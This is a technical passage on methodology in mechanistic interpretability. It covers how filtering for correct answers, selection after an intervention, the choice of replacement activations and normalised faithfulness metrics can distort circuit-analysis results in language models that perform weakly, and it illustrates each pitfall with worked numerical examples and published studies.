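A correct answer does not always mean that the model did the task. Suppose a model answers four-option questions with 59% accuracy, as Gemma-2 2B does on ARC (Challenge), and that it either knows the answer or picks an option uniformly at random. If k is the share of questions it knows, then

k + (1 − k)/4 = 0.59

so k is about 0.45. The model guesses on the other 55% of questions and gets a quarter of them right, which is about 14% of all questions. Guesses therefore make up 0.14/0.59, or about 23%, of its correct answers.

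These guesses can make a correct hypothesis look worse. If a patch has the predicted effect on 95% of the questions the model answers reliably, but on only 25% of those it guesses, IIA on the filtered set is 79%. Because the filter has removed every wrong answer, the researcher may wrongly blame her hypothesis for the patches that fail.

Requiring a correct answer on the source input as well removes most of the lucky guesses, provided that a model that knows the answer to one question in the pair also knows the answer to the other. That is plausible when the source input only rearranges the options. The model then gets both right by knowledge on 45.3% of pairs and by luck on (1 − k)/16, or 3.4%, so guesses make up about 7% of the pairs that are kept. Requiring a third correct answer would cut this to about 2%.

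If the two questions test unrelated facts, filtering pairs makes the problem worse. Each correct answer still has a 23% chance of being a guess, so about 41% of the remaining pairs contain at least one guess. The retention rate helps to distinguish the two situations because, under this model of guessing, filtering keeps 49% of pairs if knowledge is fully shared and 35% if it is independent.

Real models may not guess uniformly. A model that chooses the first option whenever it is unsure will be right every time the answer comes first, however the researcher rewords the question. A source input reveals this habit if it moves the answer to another position, but not if it only replaces the option letters. At a given accuracy, guesses also make up more of the correct answers when there are fewer options. With the same 59% accuracy on yes/no questions, a model that either knows an answer or guesses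 uniformly would know only 18% of the answers, and about 69% of its correct answers would be guesses.

### Correct answers reached in different ways

Repeating a question cannot rule out a shortcut that reliably gives the right answer. In *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024) give the example of a model that completes "Astrid Lindgren was born in" with "Sweden". The model may have learned where she was born, or it may only associate Swedish-sounding names with Sweden. They examined 1,209 facts that GPT-2 XL completes correctly, drawn from the dataset behind the original causal-tracing work. For 510 of them, the model probably relied on such a shortcut. They also found 365 facts so obscure that the model was unlikely to have memorised them. The two groups may overlap, so together they cover between 42% and 72% of the supposedly known facts.

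To find out whether these differences affect causal tracing, Saynova and colleagues built separate sets of prompts. They counted a prediction as confident if it was among the model's top three for at least five paraphrases of the question, and otherwise as a guess. The exact recall examples were confident, correct predictions about well-known subjects, with no sign of a shortcut. For the shortcut examples, they used invented people, because the model could not have memorised anything about them.

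Exact recall depended strongly on the middle layers at the last token of the subject's name, especially on their MLP blocks, which process each text position separately. Earlier work had taken this pattern as evidence that those blocks store facts. Guesses depended more on late layers at the end of the prompt, and no location was decisive for shortcuts. Saynova and colleagues then mixed 330 examples of exact recall, 340 shortcuts and 330 guesses. The average again peaked in the middle layers, even though two thirds of the examples did not show that peak on their own.

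The mixture includes guesses that could be wrong and questions about invented people, which have no right answer, so it is not a sample of correct answers. Saynova and colleagues therefore do not claim to have proved that earlier results came from such mixtures. They also warn that their filters detect only the possibility of a shortcut and miss some cases. Still, the experiment shows that an average over "known" facts can reflect a mechanism that the model uses for only a minority of them. Filtering for correctness does not solve this problem, so a researcher who wants to study recall needs additional criteria, such as agreement across paraphrases.

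### Selecting before and after the intervention

The selection discussed above uses the model's unaltered answers, which the intervention cannot affect. A researcher may also select by results after the intervention, for example by keeping only the prompts whose answer changed. This is a more serious error because the intervention then affects which prompts are included. Statisticians have studied this problem in medical trials for decades. *Causal Inference* (2017), a review, notes that adjusting for a variable the treatment may have affected, as if it were a characteristic patients had before treatment, generally biases the estimated effect.

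Death is the clearest example. *Estimating the palliative effect of percutaneous endoscopic gastrostomy in an observational registry* concerns the effect of a feeding tube on an outcome that doctors cannot measure in patients who have died. If the tube keeps some frail patients alive, the survivors who had it will be frailer on average than those who did not, so comparing the two groups could make the tube appear harmful because it saves lives.

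*Principal Stratification in Causal Inference* (Frangakis and Rubin, 2002) proposes solving this by grouping patients according to what would happen to them under each treatment. In the feeding-tube example, some patients would survive either way, some only with the tube, some only without it, and some in neither case. Treatment determines which of a patient's two possible results occurs but does not change the pair, so each group, called a *principal stratum*, is fixed in advance. As *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) explains, the pair works like a characteristic measured before treatment, and a comparison within a stratum gives a causal effect for that subgroup. For the feeding tube, the relevant comparison is among patients who would survive either way.

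In medicine, nobody can observe a patient both with and without the treatment, so researchers need extra assumptions to estimate the effects, as Jiang and Ding (2020) point out in *Identification of Causal Effects Within Principal Strata Using Auxiliary Variables*. With a language model, a researcher can run the same prompt with and without the intervention. If decoding is greedy and rounding errors don't change the output, she can see exactly which stratum each prompt belongs to. The table gives an invented result for 100 prompts.

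| Stratum | Without the intervention | With the intervention | Prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | Right | Right | 50 |
| Broken | Right | Wrong | 15 |
| Repaired | Wrong | Right | 10 |
| Always wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 25 |

Over all 100 prompts, accuracy falls from 65% to 60%. Correct-only filtering keeps the 65 always-right and broken prompts, and 15 of these (23%) become wrong. This is a valid result about the prompts that the model initially gets right. However, the filter excludes the 10 repaired prompts, and accuracy in the filtered set starts at 100% and can only fall. An intervention that broke 10 prompts and repaired 10 others would leave overall accuracy unchanged, but accuracy in the filtered set would fall to about 85%.

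If the researcher instead keeps only the prompts the model answered correctly before the intervention and incorrectly after it, the failure rate is 100% by definition for any intervention that breaks at least one prompt. Keeping every prompt the model answered incorrectly after the intervention also inflates the effect. The sample then includes the 15 broken prompts and the 25 the model got wrong both before and after, so accuracy falls from 38% to zero.

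Discarding runs because of their output after an intervention can inflate the success rate, even if it looks like routine data cleaning. Suppose a researcher patches the office-keys sentence 100 times and predicts that the model will answer "Tom". It answers "Tom" 54 times, "Anna" 6 times and some other word 40 times. If she discards those last 40 runs, her success rate rises from 54% to 90%, although the patch may have caused those failures by disrupting the model. If she wants to study only the choice between names, she should compare prompts on which both the unaltered and the patched runs produce a name, and report the 40 other answers separately.

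When a model's answers are sampled, some prompts pass the filter by chance. Accuracy on those prompts would fall in a second run even without an intervention, so the run used to select prompts should not also be the baseline for measuring the intervention's effect.

### ChartAttack before and after selection

Ortiz-Barajas, Tonglet and colleagues (2026) report unusually clear figures on the size of this effect in *ChartAttack*. They study whether misleading chart designs, such as a truncated axis, cause models that read images to answer questions wrongly. They change the input rather than the activations, but the selection problem is the same. To build a dataset of effective examples, they showed three models each chart in its original and distorted forms, and kept the chart if most of the models answered correctly on the original and wrongly on the distorted version. Of 139,095 candidates,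 24,900 (17.9%) remained.

| Distortion | Candidates kept | Accuracy drop before selection | Accuracy drop after selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| All distortions | 17.9% | 10.4 points | 71.1 points |
| 3D effect | 39.4% | 32.1 points | 78.4 points |
| Truncated axis | 5.2% | −0.3 points | 66.2 points |
| Unusual order of items | 5.1% | −3.5 points | 49.6 points |

Distorting the charts lowered accuracy from 63.4% to 53.0% before selection, and from 84.3% to 13.2% among the selected charts. The selection rule guarantees much of this difference. It keeps a chart only if at least two of the three models answer correctly on the original and at least two answer incorrectly on the distorted version, so average accuracy on a selected chart is at least 67% for the original and at most 33% for the distorted version. Any type of distortion among the selected charts must therefore show a drop of at least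 33 points. Truncated axes had essentially no average effect before selection, but they appear very harmful afterward.

Accuracy on the discarded charts, the 82% that did not pass, can be calculated from the same figures. It was about 58.8% on the originals and 61.7% on the distorted versions, so the distortions coincided with a small improvement that doesn't show up when only the selected charts are reported.

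Ortiz-Barajas and colleagues say that their dataset is a collection of hard cases and does not estimate how well an arbitrary distortion works. They note that the 10.4-point drop before selection shows the effect is partly real. Selecting hard cases is a sensible way to build a test of robustness. When they evaluated 19 other models on new distortions of charts from the main test set, the average drop was 17.2 points, far below 71.1. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the original charts still came from the selected dataset and the new distortions came from a different method.

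The counterpart in activation patching would be to collect the prompts on which a patch changed the answer and then report how strongly the patch affects the answers to those prompts. Those prompts are useful for studying how the patch works when it succeeds. To estimate how often it succeeds, the researcher needs a new set of prompts not selected by outcome.

### Comparing models and training checkpoints

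Keeping only the prompts a model answers correctly without intervention is safe when researchers are studying an intervention's effect on that one model. It is a problem when they filter separately for two models and compare the results, because they are then testing each model on a different set of prompts.

Skipping the filter does not make the comparison fair either. Ortiz-Barajas and colleagues report that misleading charts reduced accuracy by 15.8 points for the 1-billion-parameter version of InternVL-3.5, 21.3 for the 8-billion version and 26.6 for the 38-billion version. But the larger versions had more correct answers to lose, and they generally failed less often on the questions that each had initially answered correctly. For example, suppose a weaker model starts at 50% accuracy and a stronger one at 85%, and an intervention makes 40% of the weaker model's correct answers wrong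 but only 30% of the stronger model's. If the intervention corrects no wrong answers, accuracy falls by 20 points in the weaker model and 25.5 in the stronger one.

The failure rate on initially correct answers removes the difference in starting accuracy, but it compares the models on prompts of different difficulty. For example, suppose two models use the same mechanism on 200 prompts, half easy and half hard, and both have an IIA of 90% on easy prompts and 60% on hard ones. For simplicity, the researcher filters only on the base input. The weaker model gets 90 easy and 10 hard prompts right, so its IIA after filtering is 87%. The stronger model gets all 100 easy prompts and 80 hard ones right, so its IIA is 77%. The hypothesis appears to fit the stronger model worse only because filtering left that model with a larger share of hard prompts.

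Mueller and colleagues filter the inputs in their benchmark separately for each model. Llama is far more accurate than Gemma at addition, so their scores on the carry variable, where Llama leads, almost certainly come from different sets of sums. If patching is least reliable on the sums Gemma gets wrong, filtering favoured Gemma, and Llama's lead would be wider on a common set. The published scores do not show whether this is the case.

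The same problem arises when a researcher compares training checkpoints, the saved versions of a model from different stages of training, to learn how training changed a mechanism. Training is the treatment and the ability to answer a prompt is one of its results, so filtering each checkpoint separately repeats the error of comparing surviving patients from two treatment groups. A hypothesis might fit less well late in training only because the model has learned to answer harder prompts, which then pass the filter. As before, the researcher can run both checkpoints on every prompt and see which ones each answers correctly.

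A *shared subset* contains only the prompts that both models answer correctly. If the stronger model in the example gets everything right that the weaker one does, the shared subset has 90 easy and 10 hard prompts, and both models score 87%, as they should. This is the simplest remedy, and it suits testing whether two models handle the same solved prompts in the same way. However, the weakest model determines which prompts remain, so adding an early checkpoint can shrink the set drastically. The subset also leaves out newly learned prompts, and it may include hard prompts that the weaker model only guessed correctly. Even on shared prompts, one model may be much more confident than the other, which affects any measure based on probabilities.

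*Reweighting by difficulty* keeps each model's own filtered set but averages the results as if both sets had the same mix of easy and hard prompts. With equal weight on each type, both models in the example score 75%. Difficulty has to be measured by something other than the two models' answers, such as the number of digits in a sum or the accuracy of an independent group of models. The method also needs enough correct answers at every level. The weaker model has only 10 hard prompts, and giving them half the weight raises the standard error of its score from about 3 points to about 8. If it had answered no hard prompts correctly, it would have no hard-prompt results to reweight. Prompts within a level can also differ in difficulty, and each filtered set will tend to contain the easier ones.

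*Reporting all strata* means giving separate results for the prompts that both models get right, those that only one gets right, and those that neither does. In the example:

| Prompts | Number | Weaker model's IIA | Stronger model's IIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 100 | 87% | 87% |
| Only the stronger model right | 80 | Needs a different target | 64% |
| Neither right | 20 | Needs a different target | Needs a different target |

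Unlike the other remedies, this one shows where the stronger model's lower average comes from. Its main drawback is that the researcher must find a target other than the task label wherever a model is wrong. Small strata also give noisy estimates. But the first row already gives the shared-subset result, and if the table is also divided by difficulty, other researchers can compute the result for a different mixture.

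The choice matters less when researchers compare conditions within one model. Saynova and colleagues built a separate dataset for each model because models differ in which facts they can recall. Their examples of exact recall cover 191 facts for GPT-2 XL and 580 for Llama 2 7B. This difference does not affect their comparison of recall with guessing within GPT-2 XL. But anyone using these datasets to argue that Llama 2 7B recalls facts differently from GPT-2 XL would first have to repeat the experiment on the facts that both models can recall.

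## Replacement activations and effect sizes when performance is weak

After choosing the prompts and the comparison answer, a researcher must decide what to replace an activation with and how to measure the change. These decisions matter little when the intact model scores far above a damaged one, but when the two scores are close, a reasonable change of method can shrink a large effect or reverse its sign.

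### What each replacement removes

Ablating an activation rarely removes all the information it carries. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) point out that replacing an activation with its value on another prompt, or with its mean over many prompts, removes only the information that varies across those prompts. The table lists the common replacement activations and the problems each can cause in an unreliable model.

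| Replacement | What it removes | Trouble when the model is often wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Value from a paired counterfactual prompt | Whatever differs between the two runs | The model may treat both prompts alike, leaving no effect to trace |
| Value from a randomly drawn prompt | Whatever varies across the prompt set | The value carries the other run's errors |
| Mean over many prompts | Whatever varies across the prompt set | Any default answer the model falls back on survives |
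| Value from a run with noise added to key words | Much of what those words contribute | The altered input has no correct answer, and the network may enter an unnatural state |
| Learned constant | Whatever a single fixed value cannot supply | The constant may make the ablated model better at the task |
| Zeros | Everything, including what never varies | The network may enter an unnatural state |

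The office-keys sentences show how a paired prompt can fail. Suppose the model always names whoever comes first in the sentence, so it answers Anna whether Anna or Tom gives the keys. It may represent the giver accurately in both runs, but swapping that representation does not change the answer because the answer does not depend on it.

Replacing activations with their means has a different weakness. If a model favours option A by the same amount on every multiple-choice question, the means preserve that bias, so a circuit can reproduce it without including the components that cause it. Anyone trying to explain the model's wrong answers may want those components in the circuit, which is a reason to replace activations with zeros instead.

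Miller and colleagues demonstrate the difference with a tiny transformer compiled from a known program. At each position, the program outputs the proportion of characters so far that are x's. One connection supplies only the positions of the characters, which are the same for every input. The connection therefore counts as part of the circuit if its value is replaced with zero, which breaks the program, but not if it is replaced with the value from another input, which changes nothing. Three automatic search methods had seemed to miss part of the correct circuit because they used values from other inputs, while the reference circuit assumed zeros. When the reference circuit assumed the same replacement as the methods, all three recovered it perfectly.

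In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) compared adding noise with replacing key words with similar ones. On 145 pairs of factual prompts, where GPT-2 XL was only 49.0% accurate, noise produced a peak in the middle layers two to five times as high as word replacement did. On the recipient task, noise made one attention head look harmful, although earlier work had found it helpful. Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise disrupts the network's normal mechanisms and recommend word replacement.

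Learned constants are meant to harm performance as little as possible, and Mueller and colleagues train theirs to minimise the loss on the task dataset. If 60% of the answers in a dataset are "yes", constants trained this way could make a fully ablated model answer "yes" every time and be right on 60% of the prompts. A weak model may be no more accurate than that with all its components intact.

### Accuracy with no room to fall

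Corruption cannot lower accuracy that is already at chance. GPT-2 Small's best score on the synthetic multiple-choice questions is 0.30, and guessing would give 0.25. Destroying every relevant component would lower accuracy by about 5 points, but the standard error of accuracy on 50 questions is more than 6 points. The experiment therefore could not show that any single component is important, even if it is.

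The same problem affects models that are somewhat better than chance. If a component accounts for 40% of a model's advantage over guessing on yes/no questions, ablating it lowers accuracy by 18 points when the model starts at 95% but by only 4 points when it starts at 60%.

Some tests of necessity are very easy to pass when the model is weak. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) counts a circuit as necessary if accuracy is close to zero when only the rest of the network remains. With greedy decoding, GPT-2 Small answers just 6% of the synthetic multiple-choice questions correctly before any ablation, so almost any set of components would pass.

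Ablation can still change a model's accuracy when that accuracy is well below chance. A model that answers 40% of balanced yes/no questions correctly has some information but uses it the wrong way round, so random replacement activations would raise its accuracy towards 50%. That improvement is evidence that the ablated components influence the answer, even though it looks like a failed ablation.

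### A mean over all prompts or only the correct ones

Suppose a model is 70% accurate and one component outputs 1 when the model answers correctly and 0 otherwise. The component's mean output is 0.7 over all prompts and 1 over those the model answers correctly. Replacing its output with the second mean changes nothing on the correctly answered prompts, so the component looks irrelevant there, even though it may determine whether the model succeeds. On the other prompts, the same replacement raises the output from 0 to 1 and may correct the answer.

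A correct-only mean can also bias the replacement activation. In the earlier addition example, half of all sums required a carry but only 35% of the correctly answered ones did. If a component outputs 1 for a carry and 0 otherwise, the correct-only mean is 0.35 instead of 0.5, which pushes the ablated model towards not carrying.

For a claim about the task as a whole, the mean activation over all prompts is the better default replacement. For a claim about only the correctly answered prompts, the mean over those prompts is suitable, but replacing activations with it cannot reveal what the prompts have in common, because the mean preserves what they share. A researcher who compares correctly and incorrectly answered prompts should use the same mean for both, because using different means could itself create a difference between them.

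The number of prompts used to compute the mean should also stay fixed. Miller and colleagues found that the published recipient circuit for GPT-2 Small scored higher as the mean included more prompts. The original study used about seven prompts per sentence template. A filter that removes half of the prompts could therefore lower the score by shrinking the sample. Token positions also have to correspond, so *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) replaces each activation with a mean taken at comparable positions.

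### Dividing by a small number

The denominator of normalised faithfulness, F = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅)), is the full model's advantage over the fully ablated model. In every row below, the circuit scores 0.2 lower than the full model.

| m(∅) | m(M) | m(C) | F |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.0 | 3.8 | 0.95 |
| 0 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.50 |
| 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.2 | −1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 3.00 |

The last row is the most misleading case. The ablated model scores higher than the full one, perhaps because the replacement activations push the model toward the right answer. This makes the denominator negative and reverses the ranking of circuits, so a worse circuit scoring 0.1 would get an F of 4.

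Sampling error adds to the problem of a small denominator. If a model's logit difference (right answer minus wrong answer) is +2 on 60% of prompts and −2 on 40%, its mean is 0.4. With 100 prompts, the standard error of that mean is about 0.2, so a 95% interval runs from roughly 0 to 0.8. Even if m(∅) is exactly 0 and m(C) is exactly 0.4, the data are compatible with any F from about 0.5 upwards.

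The result also depends on whether the researcher averages before or after dividing. Suppose m(∅) is 0, the model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.1, and the circuit's are 3 and 0.5. Dividing the averages gives 1.75/2.05, or 0.85. Dividing on each prompt first gives ratios of 0.75 and 5, which average 2.88. If the model had been slightly wrong on the second prompt, with −0.1 instead of 0.1, the ratio of averages would rise only to 0.90, but the average of ratios would drop to −2.13.

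Both versions appear in published work. Miller and colleagues tried each on the recipient circuit, using a formula without m(∅), and the average of ratios was substantially higher. A few prompts scored in the tens of thousands of percent. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) also averages ratios, and reports values much lower or much higher than 1 for Pythia-70M.

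Researchers disagree about what such extremes mean. Miller and colleagues find them concerning, because a circuit that matches a model on average but not on individual prompts may score well because its errors cancel out. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, regard the variation as largely benign. They measure unfaithfulness as the distance between F and 1. For one sentence, it was 0.27 with a circuit of 31 connections, then rose to around 80 as they added more connections. Across sentences, the extreme values usually occurred where the full model barely responded to the change of prompt, which makes F's denominator tiny. The gap between circuit and model before division tended to be smaller on those sentences.

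Their evidence explains the huge numbers, but it is less reassuring for an unreliable model. A difference of 0.3 logits between the circuit and the model matters little when the model's preferred answer leads by 4 logits, but it can reverse the answer when the lead is 0.1. Wu, Tonin and Cevher also found negative denominators only very rarely, on tasks such as choosing between singular and plural verbs. A model that is wrong on 40% of prompts could produce many of them. The undivided gap avoids both problems, so it is worth reporting beside F.

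### One circuit under five measures

A circuit can have an F of 1 without matching the model's logit difference on any prompt. Suppose a model answers ten two-choice questions. Its logit difference is +2 on six of them and −2 on the other four, for a mean of 0.4, and the fully ablated model scores 0 on all ten. A circuit with a logit difference of +0.4 on every question also has a mean of 0.4, so F is 1. But the model answers 60% of the questions correctly and the circuit answers all of them correctly, so error agreement is zero.

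The table applies the same formula to five measures, treating the two answers as the only possible ones.

| Measure | Full model | Circuit | Fully ablated | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit difference | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Accuracy | 60% | 100% | 50% | 5.00 |
| Probability of the right answer | 0.576 | 0.599 | 0.500 | 1.30 |
| Log probability of the right answer | −0.927 | −0.513 | −0.693 | −0.77 |
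| KL divergence from the full model | 0 | 0.317 | 0.328 | 0.03 |

The circuit scores perfectly on logit difference, but its outputs are hardly closer to the model's in Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence than those of an ablated network that always gives each answer 50%. F is negative for log probability because this metric penalises confident errors so heavily that the full model scores worse than guessing. The accuracy score of 5 at least shows that something is wrong, since no faithful circuit should gain five times the model's advantage.

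Zhang and Nanda recommended logit difference in 2023, partly because probability can miss components that hurt performance. On the recipient task with word replacement, logit difference detected both of the known harmful heads, while probability detected only one. A probability near zero can't fall much further, so the effect of a component that lowers it may be too small to notice.

Later work still uses logit difference, but with cautions. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that it can rise because a patch has damaged the network. If an unaltered run favours the wrong answer, any damage that pushes the two answers towards equal probability looks like an improvement. In the ten-question example, setting every logit difference to 0 would raise the average on the four wrong answers by 2 without supplying any correct information. Heimersheim and Nanda advise checking the two answers separately to see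 whether the right one gained or the wrong one lost. This check is essential for a weak model, whose unaltered runs often favour the wrong answer.

KL divergence counts the model's errors that a circuit fails to reproduce, but it does not measure whether a patch helped or hurt, and it includes differences in the probabilities of words irrelevant to the task. Wu, Tonin and Cevher also found that it became infinite for Pythia-160M because very small probabilities were rounded to zero. Computing with log probabilities throughout avoids this, and comparing only the candidate answers excludes the irrelevant words.

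Papers still use different metrics. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* measures faithfulness by KL divergence and also reports accuracy and the right answer's probability. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* divides the right answer's logit by the largest logit of any answer. That ratio cannot rise further once the right answer has the largest logit, and it depends on an arbitrary zero point. If the right answer's logit is 18 and the largest is 20, the ratio is 0.9, but subtracting 15 from every logit lowers it to 0.6 without changing the output probabilities.

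For an unreliable model, a sensible minimum is to report logit difference to show the direction of an effect, a comparison with the model's own output to show closeness, and accuracy to show the practical result. When these measures disagree, as in the table, they usually reveal something that a single score would miss.

### Rewarding help or rewarding closeness

Components that hurt performance pose a problem for any score that measures only success. A circuit that includes half of the helpful components and none of the harmful ones may perform as well as the full model. Heimersheim and Nanda call this an unsolved problem. Mueller and colleagues respond by reporting two scores, both computed from F across circuit sizes from 0.1% to 100% of the network's connections. The integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve of F, where higher is better. The integrated circuit-model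 distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and 1, where 0 is best.

Suppose method A finds circuits with an F of 1.4 at every size up to half the network, and method B finds circuits with an F of 0.6. Both must reach 1 when the circuit includes everything. Drawing straight lines between the measured sizes, as the benchmark does, gives these scores:

| Method | F up to half the network | CPR | CMD |
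|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.4 | 1.3 | 0.3 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.3 |

Method A scores better on CPR. Its circuits outperform the model, perhaps because they leave out harmful components. On CMD, the methods are equally far from the model. A is more useful to a researcher who wants to know which components support the right answer. Someone studying why the model fails may learn little from A, because the components its circuits leave out could be the cause of the failures.

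The difference between the two scores matters more for weak models. If the full model has a mean logit difference of 4 and the ablated model has a mean of 0, a circuit needs a mean of 8 to reach an F of 2. If the full model's mean is 0.4, the circuit needs only 0.8, so omitting one harmful component could largely determine CPR.

The benchmark's results do not show a simple link between task accuracy and CMD. On ARC (Easy), the best method scores 0.04 for Gemma-2 2B and 0.11 for Llama-3.1 8B, although Gemma is less accurate. The replacement activations used in the search have a clearer effect on CMD. For GPT-2 Small on the recipient task, one method scores 0.03 when it searches with counterfactual prompts, 0.29 with means and 0.30 with learned constants. Mueller and colleagues expected counterfactual prompts to have this advantage, because they also used them to evaluate every circuit.

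### Setting a minimum effect

One practical guard against tiny denominators is to exclude cases where there is hardly any effect to explain. Xun (2026), in *Evidence-Type Competition*, did this with small transformers trained to predict how one variable responds when someone sets another. Some prompts contained observational records whose correlation ran opposite to the true causal effect, and the model often copied the wrong direction. Setting the values in those records to zero tended to correct it. Xun then patched activations from the run with zeroed records into the run with the original ones and calculated a release ratio:

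R = (s(patched) − s(original)) / (s(zeroed) − s(original))

Here s is the slope of the model's predicted response, and R is 1 when the patch has the same effect as zeroing the records. Xun excluded cases in which the total effect, which is the denominator of R, was 0.05 or less. An error of 0.02 in the patched slope changes R by 0.4 when the total effect is 0.05, but only by 0.04 when it is 0.5.

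The exclusions removed few cases, leaving 8 of 10, 8 of 9 and 17 of 18 in the three stages of the experiment. Patching the positions of the observational records in the early and middle layers gave an R close to 1, and the result held in a second training run.

A cut-off limits the claim to cases where the unpatched runs differ by more than the chosen amount. The patch cannot affect which cases qualify, so the cut-off avoids the bias of selecting cases by their results after an intervention. But a less responsive model might have a total effect above 0.05 in only 40 of 100 cases. An R of 0.9 would then mean that the patch explains most of the effect in those 40 cases, and would establish nothing about the other 60.

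Xun's rule also removes negative total effects of any size. These may be important in a study of unreliable models, because a strong response in the wrong direction is a consistent error that needs explaining. A rule that only required a large effect in either direction would keep such cases, and the researcher could report them separately. Under either rule, some cases near the threshold may pass by chance, so the ratio should ideally be calculated from fresh runs. If the researcher also reported the number of exclusions, the results at several thresholds and the undivided effects for all cases, readers could judge how much the threshold matters.

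### Uncertainty and random circuits

The researcher should run the full model and the circuit on the same prompts and analyse the difference between their scores on each prompt. Suppose the score is the logit difference, with a standard deviation of 2 across 100 prompts for both the model and the circuit, and the two sets of scores have a correlation of 0.9. The 95% margin of error for the difference between their means is about 0.55 if she treats them as separate samples, but about 0.18 if she uses the paired differences. For F, she can use the *bootstrap*, resampling whole prompt pairs with replacement and recalculating the entire ratio each time. If the denominator is often near zero in these resamples, a confidence interval for F is uninformative, and she should report the difference without dividing it. If answers are sampled, she also needs to run each prompt several times.

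Pairing also works when answers are scored as right or wrong. Xun compared a model that received only interventional evidence with one that received only observational records, on the same 50 test cases. The interventional model succeeded in 35 cases where the observational model failed, and the reverse happened once. If neither model were better, a split at least this uneven would have a probability of about one in a billion under the exact McNemar test, which uses only the cases where the two models differ.

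A random control shows how large a score can be without a correct hypothesis. Xun's eight selected attention heads and MLP blocks had an R of 0.20, with a 95% interval from −0.43 to 0.67, while three randomly chosen heads in one layer reached about 0.4 in absolute value. Xun concluded that the search had found no small circuit, though without the control, 0.20 might have looked like a partial success.

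Mueller and colleagues give random circuits CMD scores between 0.68 and 0.75. A method whose circuits recover nothing until they contain the whole network would score 0.75, so random circuits are close to useless and beating them is a modest achievement. Even so, one method that does not use interventions did worse than random circuits for Llama on the recipient task, scoring 0.83 against their 0.74. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* compares each of its 75 circuits with 100 random sets of the same size, and all 75 outperform their random counterparts. Comparing at equal size is especially useful for weak models because it shows how widely scores vary when the denominator is small.

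An interval around one circuit's score does not show whether new data would have produced a different circuit. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard examined this in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025), using methods that estimate each connection's importance from gradients instead of patching connections one at a time. Importance scores varied strongly between inputs. Of the ways they varied the data, bootstrap resampling produced circuits with the highest average error relative to the full model (0.440).

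Wu, Tonin and Cevher reduced this instability with a method that tracks more closely how each activation changes between two prompts. Across samples of 1,000 prompts, its circuits overlapped at least as much as those from the standard method. Differences in wording were harder to overcome. In GPT-2 Small, circuits for choosing a verb form fell into two groups depending on the sentence template, and the two groups barely overlapped. *Certified Circuits* (2026) seeks formal guarantees that a circuit will stay the same under limited changes to the dataset.

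If a model succeeds more often with one wording than another, correct-only filtering changes the mix of templates and may therefore change which circuit the search finds. Researchers can check for this by searching within each template separately and evaluating every circuit on prompts not used to find it.

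## Whether circuits reproduce a model's mistakes

Researchers have found circuits much like the invented one that had an F of 1 but shared none of the model's errors. Zhang and colleagues tested one manual and three automated ways of finding circuits, and most of the resulting circuits gave the right answer on prompts where the model went wrong.

### Two kinds of agreement

Zhang and colleagues use ranked-choice scoring for both the model and the circuit, with a fixed list of candidate answers for each prompt. Alongside error agreement, they calculate *correct agreement*, the share of the model's right answers that the circuit also gives. Both measures compare the circuit's answer with the model's. If the model answers B when D is correct, the circuit agrees only if it also answers B. To distinguish circuits that correct the model by answering D from those that make a different mistake, such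 as A, Zhang and colleagues suggest also reporting how often the circuit gives any wrong answer on the prompts the model gets wrong. They sort prompts into right and wrong using only the unaltered model's answers, so the split is the same for every circuit.

They tested eight combinations of model and task. In the docstring task, a small network without MLP blocks reads a Python function's argument list and an unfinished description of the arguments, and must name the next argument.

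| Task | Model | Test prompts | Model errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipient | GPT-2 Small | 100,000 | 884 (0.9%) |
| Docstring | Four-layer attention-only model | 10,000 | 3,536 (35%) |
| ARC (Easy) | Llama-3.1 8B | 1,188 | 91 (8%) |
| ARC (Easy) | Gemma-2 2B | 1,188 | 261 (22%) |
| ARC (Challenge) | Llama-3.1 8B | 586 | 122 (21%) |
| ARC (Challenge) | Gemma-2 2B | 586 | 237 (40%) |
| ARC (Challenge) | Qwen-2.5 0.5B | 586 | 271 (46%) |
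| Subtraction | Llama-3.1 8B | 1,000 | 56 (6%) |

They left out addition and synthetic multiple choice, whose test sets contained only seven and five errors, respectively. For the recipient task, they ran the circuits on all 884 prompts the model got wrong and a sample of 10,000 it got right.

The manual recipient circuit, published by other researchers in 2023, keeps 26 attention heads, each at one position in the sentence, and leaves every MLP block intact. The automated methods select connections rather than heads. ACDC removes connections one at a time as long as the output barely changes, EAP-IG uses gradients to estimate each connection's importance, and Edge Pruning trains a gate for each connection to be either open or shut. All three use KL divergence to measure how close the circuit's output is to the full model's, without using the task labels.

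### Right answers kept, wrong answers lost

These are the results for GPT-2 Small on the recipient task when mean activations replace everything outside the circuit:

| Circuit | F | Correct agreement | Error agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual, 26 heads | 0.956 | 99.5% | 15.2% |
| ACDC, 402 connections | 1.167 | 97.3% | 11.8% |
| EAP-IG, 6,498 connections | 0.987 | 99.1% | 41.7% |
| Edge Pruning, 256–268 connections | 1.486 | 98.3% | 11.4% |

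There are only two candidates, so tossing a coin would reproduce half of the model's errors. All four circuits reproduce fewer than half, so they mostly give the right answer where the model gives the wrong one. Overall agreement is high despite this because errors are so rare. The manual circuit agrees with the model on about 98.8% of all prompts, slightly less than a rule that always names the recipient (99.1%).

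The figures depend considerably on the replacement activations. When these come from sentences with three different names, none repeated, the manual circuit's error agreement rises to 40.6%, but its correct agreement falls to 91.2% and its F to 0.644. With learned constants, its error agreement is 10.0%. Miller and colleagues argue that the task a circuit has to perform depends on the ablation, and the range from 10% to 41% for the same 26 heads supports this. The highest error agreement for any circuit on this task is 51.4%, from EAP-IG with the three-name sentences.

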